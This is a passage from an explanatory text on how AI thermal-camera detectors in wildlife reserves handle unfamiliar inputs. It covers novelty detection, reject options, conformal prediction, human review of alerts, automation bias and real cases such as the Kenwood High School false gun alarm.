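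Despite this objection, a score that measures the wrong thing can still work when unfamiliar images also have unusual feature vectors or uncertain labels, and the far-OOD results on ImageNet suggest that they often do. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that training on large, varied collections helps. Their argument is strongest for near-OOD images, where the methods also do worst on benchmarks. They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this requires some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

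### What familiar examples alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined that need for assumptions mathematically. They asked when an algorithm that trains only on familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. In the longer version of their work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define learning as follows:

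expected [R(A(S)) − lowest possible R] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to 0 as n grows

S is a set of n familiar, labelled examples, and A(S) is the rule that the algorithm learns from them. R is a rule's average loss on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the lowest possible R is that of the best rule available to the algorithm. The learned rule doesn't have to be perfect, but its loss has to approach this minimum, within the same limit ε(n) for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

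Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this if the unfamiliar data can be anything, including data that overlaps with the familiar. Two invented reserves with identical training footage illustrate why. In that footage, 10 per cent of figures have a broken outline. At both reserves, half the people the robot later meets are villagers. At the first, every villager has a broken outline. At the second, every villager carries a load on her head. Nobody in the footage does this, and the robot always flags it.

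| Rule for broken outlines | Errors at the first reserve | Errors at the second reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 50% | 0% |
| Flag them | 5% | 5% |

The best rule flags broken outlines at the first reserve and accepts them at the second. But the algorithm receives the same footage at both, so it has no basis for applying different rules. More footage would not help, because none of it shows a villager.

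If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a detector can learn to tell them apart under some conditions but not others. For fully connected networks, a basic design in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, Fang and colleagues proved that learning is possible exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But the number of possible thermal images of 640 by 512 pixels with 256 levels of grey is about 789,000 digits long, so a guarantee that assumes unlimited training data is little help in predicting what a detector can learn from one season of footage.

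Fang and colleagues' theory offers more support for learning to detect far-OOD images, which clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that such theory is much more pessimistic than practice, where detection works reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learning, in which a single number of training examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, in which harder cases may need more. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learning, but this would not help with the two reserves, because no amount of familiar footage can distinguish them.

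### Would a novelty detector have prevented the alarm?

A novelty detector would have kept the robot from reporting the woman as a poacher only if her image produced an unusual feature vector and the detector's score reflected the difference. The threshold would also have had to flag her without overwhelming the operators with other flags, and the flag would have had to change what the robot did.

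The wet cloth breaks up her outline, which may make her feature vector unusual, unless the network discards that information, as the cat-and-dog network discarded details that didn't help it tell cats from dogs. Even if the vector is unusual, the novelty score may give the difference little weight.

In the near-OOD tests, at a threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar images, the best scores caught 27 per cent of the unfamiliar images in SSB-hard and 51 per cent in NINCO. If the same rates applied to thermal images of villagers, which the tests did not include, the robot would miss roughly half to three-quarters of them.

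Even a detector that catches most unfamiliar people can produce too many flags to check. Suppose the robot makes 100,000 detections in a season, of which 100 are novel. The threshold flags 5 per cent of the familiar detections and 60 per cent of the novel ones:

false flags = 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

correct flags = 0.60 × 100 = 60

share of flags that are correct = 60 / 5,055 = 1.2 per cent

Over a season of 100 nights, the operators would receive about 50 flags a night and find a novel case roughly every second night. Even if the detector caught all 100 novel cases, still only 2 per cent of its flags would be correct. To catch 60 novel cases and have half its flags be correct, the detector could flag no more than 0.06 per cent of familiar detections. A threshold that strict would normally catch fewer novel cases too.

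This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because unfamiliar images are common in them. In the Big Five test, 44 per cent of the images were unfamiliar, compared with 0.1 per cent of the detections in this example.

A reserve could reduce operators' workload by checking for novelty only when the robot is about to raise a poacher alarm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 detections would raise one, including all 100 novel cases. At the same rates, the check would produce 95 false flags and 60 correct ones, so 39 per cent of the flags would be correct. Operators could probably check 155 flags in a season. The other 40 novel cases would still go out as ordinary poacher alarms.

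On a wet dawn, the system might flag more than 5 per cent of familiar people, so the operators would receive more flags when the robot is least reliable. If the robot sends the same alarm whether or not it flags the woman, the rangers will respond the same way.

### Harmless people who look familiar

No novelty score can flag a misidentified person whose image closely resembles the training footage. On a dry-season night, a different villager walks past the robot in dry clothes with a pole on her shoulder. Her heat image is just like those of many poachers in that footage.

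Researchers often define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by their labels, as Park and colleagues do. By that definition the villager is OOD, because the robot has no class for villagers. But the novelty score is computed only from her image, and if OOD means unlike the inputs the training distribution produces, her image isn't OOD.

Two people who produce the same image get the same OOD score. If villagers produced the same images as the training poachers, in the same proportions, any score computed from those images would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for telling the two groups apart. A better network or a more sensitive threshold could not raise it, because the groups differ in what they are doing and why, which the images do not record.

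The same applies to a ranger who looks like a poacher on an ordinary night. He belongs to one of the robot's classes and the conditions are familiar, so he is in-distribution by either definition, but the robot may still label him a poacher.

Novelty also doesn't show that a person is innocent. A poacher who wears a rain cape for the first time may get a high OOD score, and a villager who looks like a typical poacher may get a low one. If the robot dropped every alarm flagged as novel, it would ignore the poacher and still report the villager.

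## When the system should decline to decide

In a doubtful case, instead of raising an alarm or staying silent, the robot can abstain by giving no label and referring the image to a person. Referral takes up someone's time, so the robot needs a rule for when to use it.

### Alarm, ignore or refer

Chow (1957), who was designing machines to read printed characters, assigned a loss to every kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition. Chow's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, calculated by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

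Suppose that a false alarm costs 50, a missed poacher costs 10, a referral costs 1 and a correct decision costs nothing. If p is the probability that a figure is a poacher, the expected costs are

alarm: 50 × (1 − p)

ignore: 10 × p

refer: 1

Raising an alarm has a lower expected loss than referring the case if p is above 0.98, and so does ignoring the figure if p is below 0.10. The robot should refer the case if p is between those values.

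| Probability of a poacher | Alarm | Ignore | Refer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Ignore |
| 0.50 | 25 | 5 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.976 | 1.2 | 9.76 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1 | Alarm |

If the robot uses its softmax score as p, it refers the woman's image, which scores 0.976, to a person who looks at it before any rangers set out. But her score is only just low enough for referral. If warmer ground or a different fold of the wet cloth pushed it to 0.99, the robot would raise the alarm.

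The robot calculates an expected cost of 0.5 for that alarm. But if nine in ten figures that look like her are villagers, the real probability that she is a poacher is about 0.1 and the expected cost is about 45. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong. Softmax scores are usually least accurate in unfamiliar conditions. An error in a score changes the robot's decision only if it moves the score across a threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system that alarms above 0.8 does the same thing at 0.88 as at 0.96.

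The example also assumes that the reviewer is always right. Reviewers' mistakes would raise the expected loss from a referral, and if it rose above about 8.3, referral would never be the best action.

### Who pays for each error

A false alarm about the woman mostly harms her. When the robot misses a poacher, the reserve loses animals, and when it refers a case, the reserve's staff have to check it. The managers who set the penalties for these outcomes therefore feel the effects of misses and referrals themselves, but a false alarm may look to them like just a wasted patrol. If they set the penalty for a false alarm at 5 instead of 50, the robot would raise an alarm at any score above 0.80, including the woman's 0.976.

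An alarm can lead to deaths even when it is correct. IOL's *Two poachers killed after being caught by KZN game park's hi-tech cameras* describes an alert from an AI camera in Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, South Africa, in March 2020. A reaction unit responded and shot two suspects dead, while a third escaped. Officials said the men were armed and had threatened the unit, and that police recovered a hunting rifle and knives. A mistaken alert about a villager could send out the same kind of unit.

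Under Chow's rule, managers who are most worried about poaching have a reason to lower the alarm threshold only if the robot cannot refer. Without referral, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs, here 50/60, or 0.83. Raising the cost of a missed poacher from 10 to 100 lowers it to 0.33. With referral, the same change leaves the alarm threshold at 0.98 but lowers the threshold below which the robot ignores a person from 0.10 to 0.01, so it ignores fewer people and refers more.

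### The rhino poachers of 2020

Later in 2020, poachers killed four rhinos in the same park. IOL's *Poachers evade KZN park's high-tech security and kill four rhinos* reports that the AI cameras failed to detect the poachers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 219* lists the case as a failure of an AI system, and an automatic classifier categorized it as "lack of capability or robustness".

The database entry is based on that one news report, which does not show that a classifier made a mistake. Musa Mntambo, spokesperson for the agency that runs the park, said of the poachers that the cameras "did not pick them up", but also said that the cameras do not cover every spot at once. The area was remote, and the agency did not know where the poachers had entered. Mntambo added that poachers can come in as paying guests. If these poachers did, a camera might have correctly identified them as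 people without giving anyone a reason to act.

The case shows how much harm a miss can do, but it doesn't show that a lower alarm threshold would have saved the rhinos. If no camera recorded the poachers, the software had no image to score. More cameras or patrols might have helped.

Chapman and White (2020) write that a 12-month study in Kruger National Park found drones too unreliable at detecting poachers for the programme to continue. The company behind the technology blamed poor integration with the anti-poaching teams.

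A manager also can't easily work out how many rhinos the cameras save, which they would need to know to estimate the harm done by missing a poacher. The Citizen's *Rhino poaching declines at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park* (2026) reports that poachers killed 198 rhinos in the park in 2024 and 63 in 2025. But the agency credits several measures, including removing rhinos' horns and, according to the Mail & Guardian, new cameras, new sensors, and polygraph tests for all the park's law-enforcement staff.

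### Deciding fewer cases

Rhinos, patrol hours and a villager's safety have no common unit, which makes it hard to assign a numerical loss to referral. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, discuss two ways to avoid doing so. An operator can set a maximum error rate and let the system decide as many cases as possible within it, or set a minimum share of cases to decide and make the error rate as low as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system decides a case if the expected loss is below a threshold.

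A selective classifier decides only some cases, and the share it decides is its coverage. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs the option to abstain. They ranked about 5,000 labelled images by largest softmax score and searched for a threshold that would keep errors below a target, with 99.9 per cent certainty. They tested the threshold on about 5,000 other images.

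| Target error rate | Share of images decided | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The network misclassified about 6.5 per cent of the images when it had to classify every one. Declining to classify about a fifth of them removed most of its errors.

Such a guarantee takes a lot of labelled data. If a classifier makes no mistakes on m test cases, the highest error rate b that is still plausible at 99.9 per cent certainty solves

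(1 − b)^m = 0.001

If the system makes no mistakes on 100 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is 6.7 per cent. An operator would need 688 cases without a mistake to guarantee an error rate below 1 per cent, or about 917 with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which uses the same cases to choose the threshold. The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same distribution.

Abstention helps most when the classifier gives its wrong answers the lowest confidence scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, the ideal system could decide 80 per cent of cases with no errors. If it had to decide 90 per cent, its accuracy would be 0.80/0.90, or 89 per cent. Real systems fall short because some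 images are ambiguous, the classifier is too weak, the ranking is wrong, there is too little test data or the conditions have changed.

Rabanser and Papernot also find that corrections such as temperature scaling do little to close this gap, because they rarely change the ranking. If the robot has to refer a tenth of its cases, it will refer nearly the same ones with or without the correction. The correction matters more under Chow's rule, which compares the score itself with a fixed threshold.

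Because most of the robot's encounters are with animals, a reserve should also set a separate error target for people.

### Likely errors and unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, used when a classifier cannot reliably choose between labels, from novelty rejection, used when an input is too unlike the training data. A distant figure on a dry-season night, holding what could be a rifle or a pole, is ambiguous but familiar. A ranger in a rain cape may be unfamiliar even if the robot labels her correctly.

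Chow's rule and selective classification usually reject images for being ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, because they rely on scores that don't show whether the training data contained similar images. A selective classifier with a threshold of 0.95 would accept the woman's classification, which scored 0.976. A novelty score could give a separate reason to refer her case, if it detected anything unusual about her image.

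The robot could refer a case for either reason, but each needs its own test. Hendrickx and colleagues write that the test data should contain examples of whatever the system is meant to reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv's test images all belonged to the network's ten classes, so their error guarantee doesn't cover images from any other class.

### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and keeps the share of sets that leave out the true label at a chosen rate. The most practical version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. For an error rate of 10 per cent, the steps are:

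1. The developers set aside 199 labelled cases that they did not use for training.
2. They give each case a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the softmax score of its true label.
3. They sort the scores and take the 180th smallest as the threshold, because (199 + 1) × 0.90 = 180.
4. For a new image, the program computes the strangeness of every possible label and keeps those at or below the threshold.

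The method relies on the 199 old cases and the new one being exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival was equally likely. If there are no ties, the strangeness of the new case's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The program leaves out the true label only if it lands in one of the top 20 places, which has a probability of 20/200, or 10 per cent. This holds even for a poor classifier, but its sets will contain more labels.

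If the 180th score is 0.60, the program keeps every label with a softmax score of at least 0.40. A distant figure that scores 0.05 for animal, 0.45 for ranger and 0.50 for poacher gets the set {ranger, poacher}, so the robot refers the case. The woman gets the set {poacher}, so the robot raises an alarm.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a set with two labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection. Whether an empty set indicates novelty depends on the strangeness score. If the threshold were 0.35, a label would need a softmax score of at least 0.65 to be included, and the distant figure would get an empty set even though it is ambiguous, not new.

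### What the 90 per cent covers

The promise is an average over all cases. In the season counted earlier, 900 of the robot's 1,000 encounters were with animals. If its sets contained the true label for every animal and for none of the 100 people, they would be right exactly 90 per cent of the time.

Developers can set a separate threshold for each class, but they need enough examples of each. At a 10 per cent error rate, a class needs at least nine examples. With fewer, the program would have to include that label in every set of possible labels.

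The overall error rate also doesn't apply when the robot acts on a single label. Suppose a classifier has only the labels "ranger" and "poacher", and 10 per cent of its sets leave out the correct one. Half the sets contain both labels and none is empty. Sets with both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors are in the other half, and 20 per cent of the single-label answers are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that several earlier papers used an incorrect formula for the single-label error rate.

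A reserve that cares most about false alarms can limit them directly with conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this method as a possible bridge to selective prediction. The developers could raise the alarm threshold until the robot gave no more than 3 false alarms in the 199 cases. The expected rate in new encounters would then be at most (3 + 1)/200, or 2 per cent, again only if old and new cases are exchangeable.

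Cases from dry-season nights are not exchangeable with cases from a wet dawn. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee fails if either the images or the mix of classes changes, and recommends collecting new labelled cases for each setting. If the robot has ten encounters a day and one day in ten is wet, collecting 199 wet cases would take about 200 days.

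Even with wet cases, the robot could not label the woman correctly if its labels stayed the same. It builds its sets from animal, ranger and poacher, so none can contain "villager". If 30 per cent of the figures it meets are villagers, at most 70 per cent of its sets can contain the right label, however large they are.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) handles missing classes with a "joker", a placeholder for any class not yet seen. The method tests whether a new case might belong to an unseen class, and adds the joker to the set of possible classes if it cannot rule this out. The test is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of case from the share of past cases that were the only ones of their kind. If 6 of 200 visitors were each doing something no other visitor did, the next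 visitor would have about a 3 per cent chance of doing something new.

This method would have required the robot's labellers to record beekeepers, herders and fishermen separately instead of calling every stranger a poacher. It also assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, so it suits rare visitors who may turn up at any time but not a group that starts coming when the rains begin.

### Conformal methods for changing conditions

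Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new conditions. Suppose a tenth of the labelled cases come from wet mornings, but half of the new ones will. Each wet case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each dry case a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so a wet case counts nine times as much when the program sets the threshold.

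Reweighting the old data works only for covariate shift, where the correct labels stay the same. The weights must also be known or estimated, and the old data must contain some cases like the new ones. The robot's footage includes no wet mornings, so there are no such cases to weight more heavily. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with a related case, in which the proportions of different groups change by an unknown amount, but its image tests use new mixtures of familiar groups.

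Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It adjusts the error level after every case:

new level = old level + 0.01 × (0.10 − error)

The error is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise. After a mistake, a level of 0.10 falls to 0.091 and the sets become larger. After a correct set, the level rises by 0.001. Over a long period, about 10 per cent of sets will be wrong, though the errors may cluster when conditions change.

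The method needs the true label after every case, and rangers usually learn it only for people they go to check. If they learned it every time, and more than a tenth of the figures were villagers, the error level would keep falling until every set contained all three labels. The sets would still be wrong about villagers, but the robot would refer everyone instead of raising alarms.

Another group of methods assumes a limit on the size of the shift. If two distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation, the probability of any event differs between them by at most ρ. The guarantee therefore falls by at most ρ, as *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its own method. If ρ were 0.2, a 90 per cent guarantee would fall to 70 per cent at worst. To rely on this bound in the rainy season, an operator would have to know ρ before the rains began.

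*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests methods of this kind on ImageNet photographs with five levels of artificial damage, after setting the thresholds on clean images. Ordinary split conformal prediction failed under every shift. The methods that allowed for a shift included the true label in their sets more often, but they all got worse as the damage increased. Allowing for a larger shift also made the sets larger, so a robot using these methods would refer more cases.

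*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a study of systems that learn by copying demonstrations, concludes that no guarantee can hold under every shift in conditions unless the system makes assumptions about the shift or sometimes declines to act. It also describes a stricter option, in which a system rejects a whole set of new conditions instead of judging case by case. A reserve could do this by turning off the "poacher" label on wet mornings, so that the robot reports only that it has found a person.

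## What happens after the alarm: human review and the robot's response

Even if a reserve can't stop the robot from labelling the woman a poacher, it can decide what happens next. The robot could save a record, look again, ask a person to check the image, call out rangers or approach her itself. How much the mistake harms her depends on which of these the robot does.

### Five responses to one label

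| Response | Harm to the woman if the label is wrong | How the reserve can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Save a record | A file describes her as a poacher | Delete the file and every copy |
| Look again | A machine watches or follows her | Withdraw the robot |
| Ask a reviewer | A stranger sees her image | Cancel the alert |
| Send rangers | Armed people set out expecting a criminal | Recall them before they meet her |
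| Confront her | Fear, detention, injury or death | Release her, though an injury may be permanent |

A saved record does little harm until someone uses it. The mistake can spread if developers train the next detector on the record, or if rangers consult it when they see the same person again. Labeling the record "person, unconfirmed" is safer than labeling it "poacher".

If rangers need 15 minutes to reach the woman, a reviewer has 15 minutes after they set out to correct the mistake and recall them. The reviewer doesn't have that time if the robot confronts her by itself.

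In the season counted earlier, the robot raised 80 alarms, for 32 poachers, 30 harmless people and 18 animals. If every alarm sent out a patrol, rangers would confront up to 30 harmless people. Suppose the classifier makes the same errors, but a reviewer cancels the alarms for 20 of the harmless people, 16 of the animals and, by mistake, 2 of the poachers. Rangers then go out 42 times, and 30 of those trips (71 per cent) are for poachers, up from 40 per cent. The share of all poachers they pursue falls from 80 to 75 per cent.

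### How alerts reach rangers in Kenya

In *How thermal cameras and AI are powering rhino conservation success in Kenya*, published by the conservation organisation WWF, Kent describes a project that WWF and the camera maker Teledyne FLIR run in 11 Kenyan rhino reserves. At night, the system detects humans, wildlife and vehicles and alerts the camera operator, and staff then respond. Kent does not say what the operator has to check before rangers set out.

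The Kenya Wildlife Service is introducing similar technology under its 2024–2028 strategic plan, according to ATTA's *Kenya Wildlife Service Deploys AI and Drone Technology to Strengthen Conservation* (2026). Victor Matsanza, the agency's head of technology, says in Drone News Africa's *Kenya forging ahead with conservation drones* (2026) that thermal systems distinguish human from animal movement and trigger alerts "for immediate action". He also says the agency is connecting its technology to command centres and rangers' daily work. The article doesn't explain whether anyone reviews an alert before rangers act on it.

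The claims of success come from the organisations that run these programmes. Kent writes that poachers have killed no animals at Ol Pejeta Conservancy since 2017, but the cameras arrived there only in 2019, so they can't explain the first two years. Solio Game Reserve has had no poaching since its system started in late 2023, but Kent gives no earlier figures for comparison. Matsanza says drones have greatly shortened response times but gives no figures.

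None of these three accounts gives a false-alarm rate for people. That rate might not show how often rangers went out to meet villagers anyway, because when a system's label is "human", an alert about a villager is correct, and only an alert about something like a rock or an antelope counts as false. A reserve would also have to publish how many people its rangers stopped and how many of them had done nothing wrong. Mongabay reports 322 apprehensions in and around Zambia's Kafue National Park in 2021, but not how many of those people had broken the law.

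### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the woman's heat image knows that villagers gather firewood, but may be no better than the network at telling the pole from a rifle. Video of the previous minute could show her stooping to pick up branches. A map of patrols and a list of permits could also help.

Reviewers also need time. Reviewing the 50 novelty flags a night estimated earlier would take one person 100 minutes, at two minutes per flag. If 20 of those flags arrive within half an hour at dawn in wet weather, reviewing them takes 40 minutes, and the last ones may be out of date before anyone sees them.

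Even with good evidence and enough time, a reviewer may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, or to overlook what the machine fails to report. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though fully reliable gauges contradicted it.

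Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
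|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These experiments did not test rangers or thermal images, so the percentages may not apply to a reserve. But if rangers react similarly, a reviewer who sees "poacher, 0.976" beside the woman's image is less likely to notice the mistake than one who sees the image alone. The reserve could ask reviewers to label the image before showing them the robot's label. That would take longer and would not help if the image itself were ambiguous.

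Reviewers can also reject most of what a system flags. Matthews reports that staff at Omnilert's monitoring service, who check the gun-detection software's alerts in Baltimore County, filtered out 96 per cent of the objects it flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same period, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than 4 calls. Some of the forwarded alerts that did not require a call showed replica weapons or objects that needed a closer look, so they were not all mistakes. With so few real threats, reviewers could get used to cancelling alerts and miss a real gun.

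### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Human review worked at Kenwood High School in October 2025, but police still handcuffed a student. The table combines the school district's timeline with Omnilert's account.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's staff judge that the image resembles a gun and forward the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
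| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

In *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Tsui and Sottile report that the student, Taki Allen, described officers pointing a gun at him, making him kneel and handcuffing him. The officers found only a crisp packet. According to the students' complaint, police handcuffed and searched Allen and his three friends, whereas CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained four and searched one.

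The two groups of reviewers disagreed about the image. Omnilert told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff had "verified" it before sending it on, according to *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The safety officials decided within two minutes that there was no threat. Under the district's procedure, their decision should have ended the matter, because only they could validate an alert and notify the police. Baltimore County Public Schools says other staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes".

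In practice, anyone who received the alert could pass it on. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that the alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's inspector general for education found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

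The students' lawyer says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. As of the November 2026 coverage of the lawsuit, no court had ruled on these claims.

The message also became more definite as people passed it on. Omnilert's software had flagged a possible firearm, but the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That wording left out both the software's uncertainty and the reviewers' decision that there was no gun. An operator could mislead rangers in a similar way by shortening "poacher, 0.976, unfamiliar conditions" to "poacher at the east fence".

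The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same information, and hold training twice a year. Omnilert has since said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". One way to enforce this would be to require someone to confirm an alert before anyone responds. At Kenwood, people could still act on the alarm because the cancellation was missed. If police had needed confirmation from the safety officials, the missed cancellation would have had no effect.

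Whether rangers wait for a reviewer to confirm an alert matters even more in a reserve with poor radio coverage. Drone News Africa reports that connectivity gaps in remote areas still limit the Kenya Wildlife Service's programme. If rangers respond to every alert unless someone cancels it, they may confront a villager because the cancellation never reached them. If they wait for confirmation, a lost message can let a poacher escape. A compromise is to let rangers set out at once but stop at a distance until a reviewer confirms the alert.

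### What the robot can do while it waits

When a robot is uncertain, it can also stop, keep its distance or change its viewpoint. Stopping is simple for a slow ground robot, but a drone drains its battery while hovering, and a robot that stops on a path may block the woman's way. It would be better for the robot to have a safe place to withdraw to.

A robot that keeps its distance is less intimidating to the woman but gets a poor view of her pole. By the Johnson criteria, the camera described earlier could recognise the pole only from within 5.6 metres. That distance grows in proportion to focal length, so replacing the 19 mm lens with a 95 mm one would extend it to 28 metres. The longer lens would show only about a fifth of the width of the scene. A robot could carry both, using the short lens to find people and the long one to examine them.

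The robot can also get new information by moving a few metres to one side. A pole that points towards the camera looks short from the front but shows its full length from the side. From there, the robot might also see a bundle of branches that her body had hidden, or her wet cloth against a colder background. But the robot can't wait indefinitely, because the ground is warming and the contrast may soon fade.

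### Why more frames may add little

In the earlier base-rate example, 5 in 100 people are poachers. In unfamiliar conditions, the robot gives a high score to 90 per cent of poachers and 30 per cent of harmless people, so someone with a high score in one frame has about a 14 per cent chance of being a poacher.

If the robot records ten frames and every one gets a high score, it might treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence:

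poachers: 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.0174

harmless people: 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000056

The wet cloth and the pole are in every frame. If the robot makes the same mistake about the same 30 per cent of harmless people each time, the other nine frames add nothing, and the chance that the person is a poacher is still 14 per cent. The chance would be 99.97 per cent if the robot's mistakes were independent from frame to frame.

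Most real cases are somewhere in between. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of ρ, averaging the scores of n frames reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent frames would:

effective number of frames = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 300 in ten seconds. If the correlation between frames is 0.9, those 300 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent frames, and even an unlimited number would provide no more than 1.11 would. If the correlation is 0.5, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 2 independent ones.

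More frames help when errors change from one moment to the next, as with sensor noise, motion blur or a branch that briefly hides the person. They also show movement, which a single frame cannot. Frames from a new angle or another sensor are more useful than extra frames from the same position because they are less likely to share errors. Similarly, ten human reviewers who look at one blurred image may all make the same mistake.

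### How late a warning can come

A robot can respond to unfamiliar conditions only after it detects them. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured the delay before detection for a program that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. Each run lasted 500 steps, and a disturbance began at step 166. The paper tested eight detectors against nine kinds of disturbance, such as noisy readings, delayed readings and a stuck engine control, with 20 runs of each kind.

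The delay is the number of steps between the start of the disturbance and the detector's first alarm. If there was no alarm, the researchers recorded 334 steps, the time left in the run, so a long average delay can mean late alarms, missed disturbances or both.

The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, had the longest average delay, 271.9 steps. It predicts what should happen after each action and measures how wrong the prediction is. The researchers had set its alarm threshold at its highest score on separate normal data. Its scores usually rose during a disturbance but often took a long time to pass that threshold. A detector that uses statistics of recent readings, such as their average and variation, had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but an average delay of only 49.2 steps.

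The difference was especially large when the spacecraft suddenly began to move further with each step than it should. The prediction-based detector had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297.3 steps on average to detect the change, while the one that summarises readings had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 26.9. When the same change built up gradually over 200 steps, their delays were 326.1 and 81.3 steps. A reserve that chose a detector by AUROC alone could get one whose warnings come too late.

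A short delay before the alarm doesn't always mean a detector is good, because a detector that raises many false alarms will probably raise one soon after a disturbance begins. For one kind of disturbance, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

Suppose a patrol robot checks for novelty once a second and moves towards the woman at 1 metre per second from 100 metres away. If the warning came after 49 steps, the robot would still be about 51 metres from her, but if it came after 272 steps, the robot would have reached her long before the warning. We can't tell from a simulated spacecraft how long the delay would be for a real patrol robot, and Mittag and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the benchmark rather than a general ranking of detectors.

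The robot's actions affect what it observes next. If it turns towards the woman because it has labelled her a poacher, she may hurry away, and a detector trained on footage of fleeing poachers may then give her an even higher poacher score. A rule that keeps the robot at least 50 metres from every person would reduce this risk without depending on a novelty warning.
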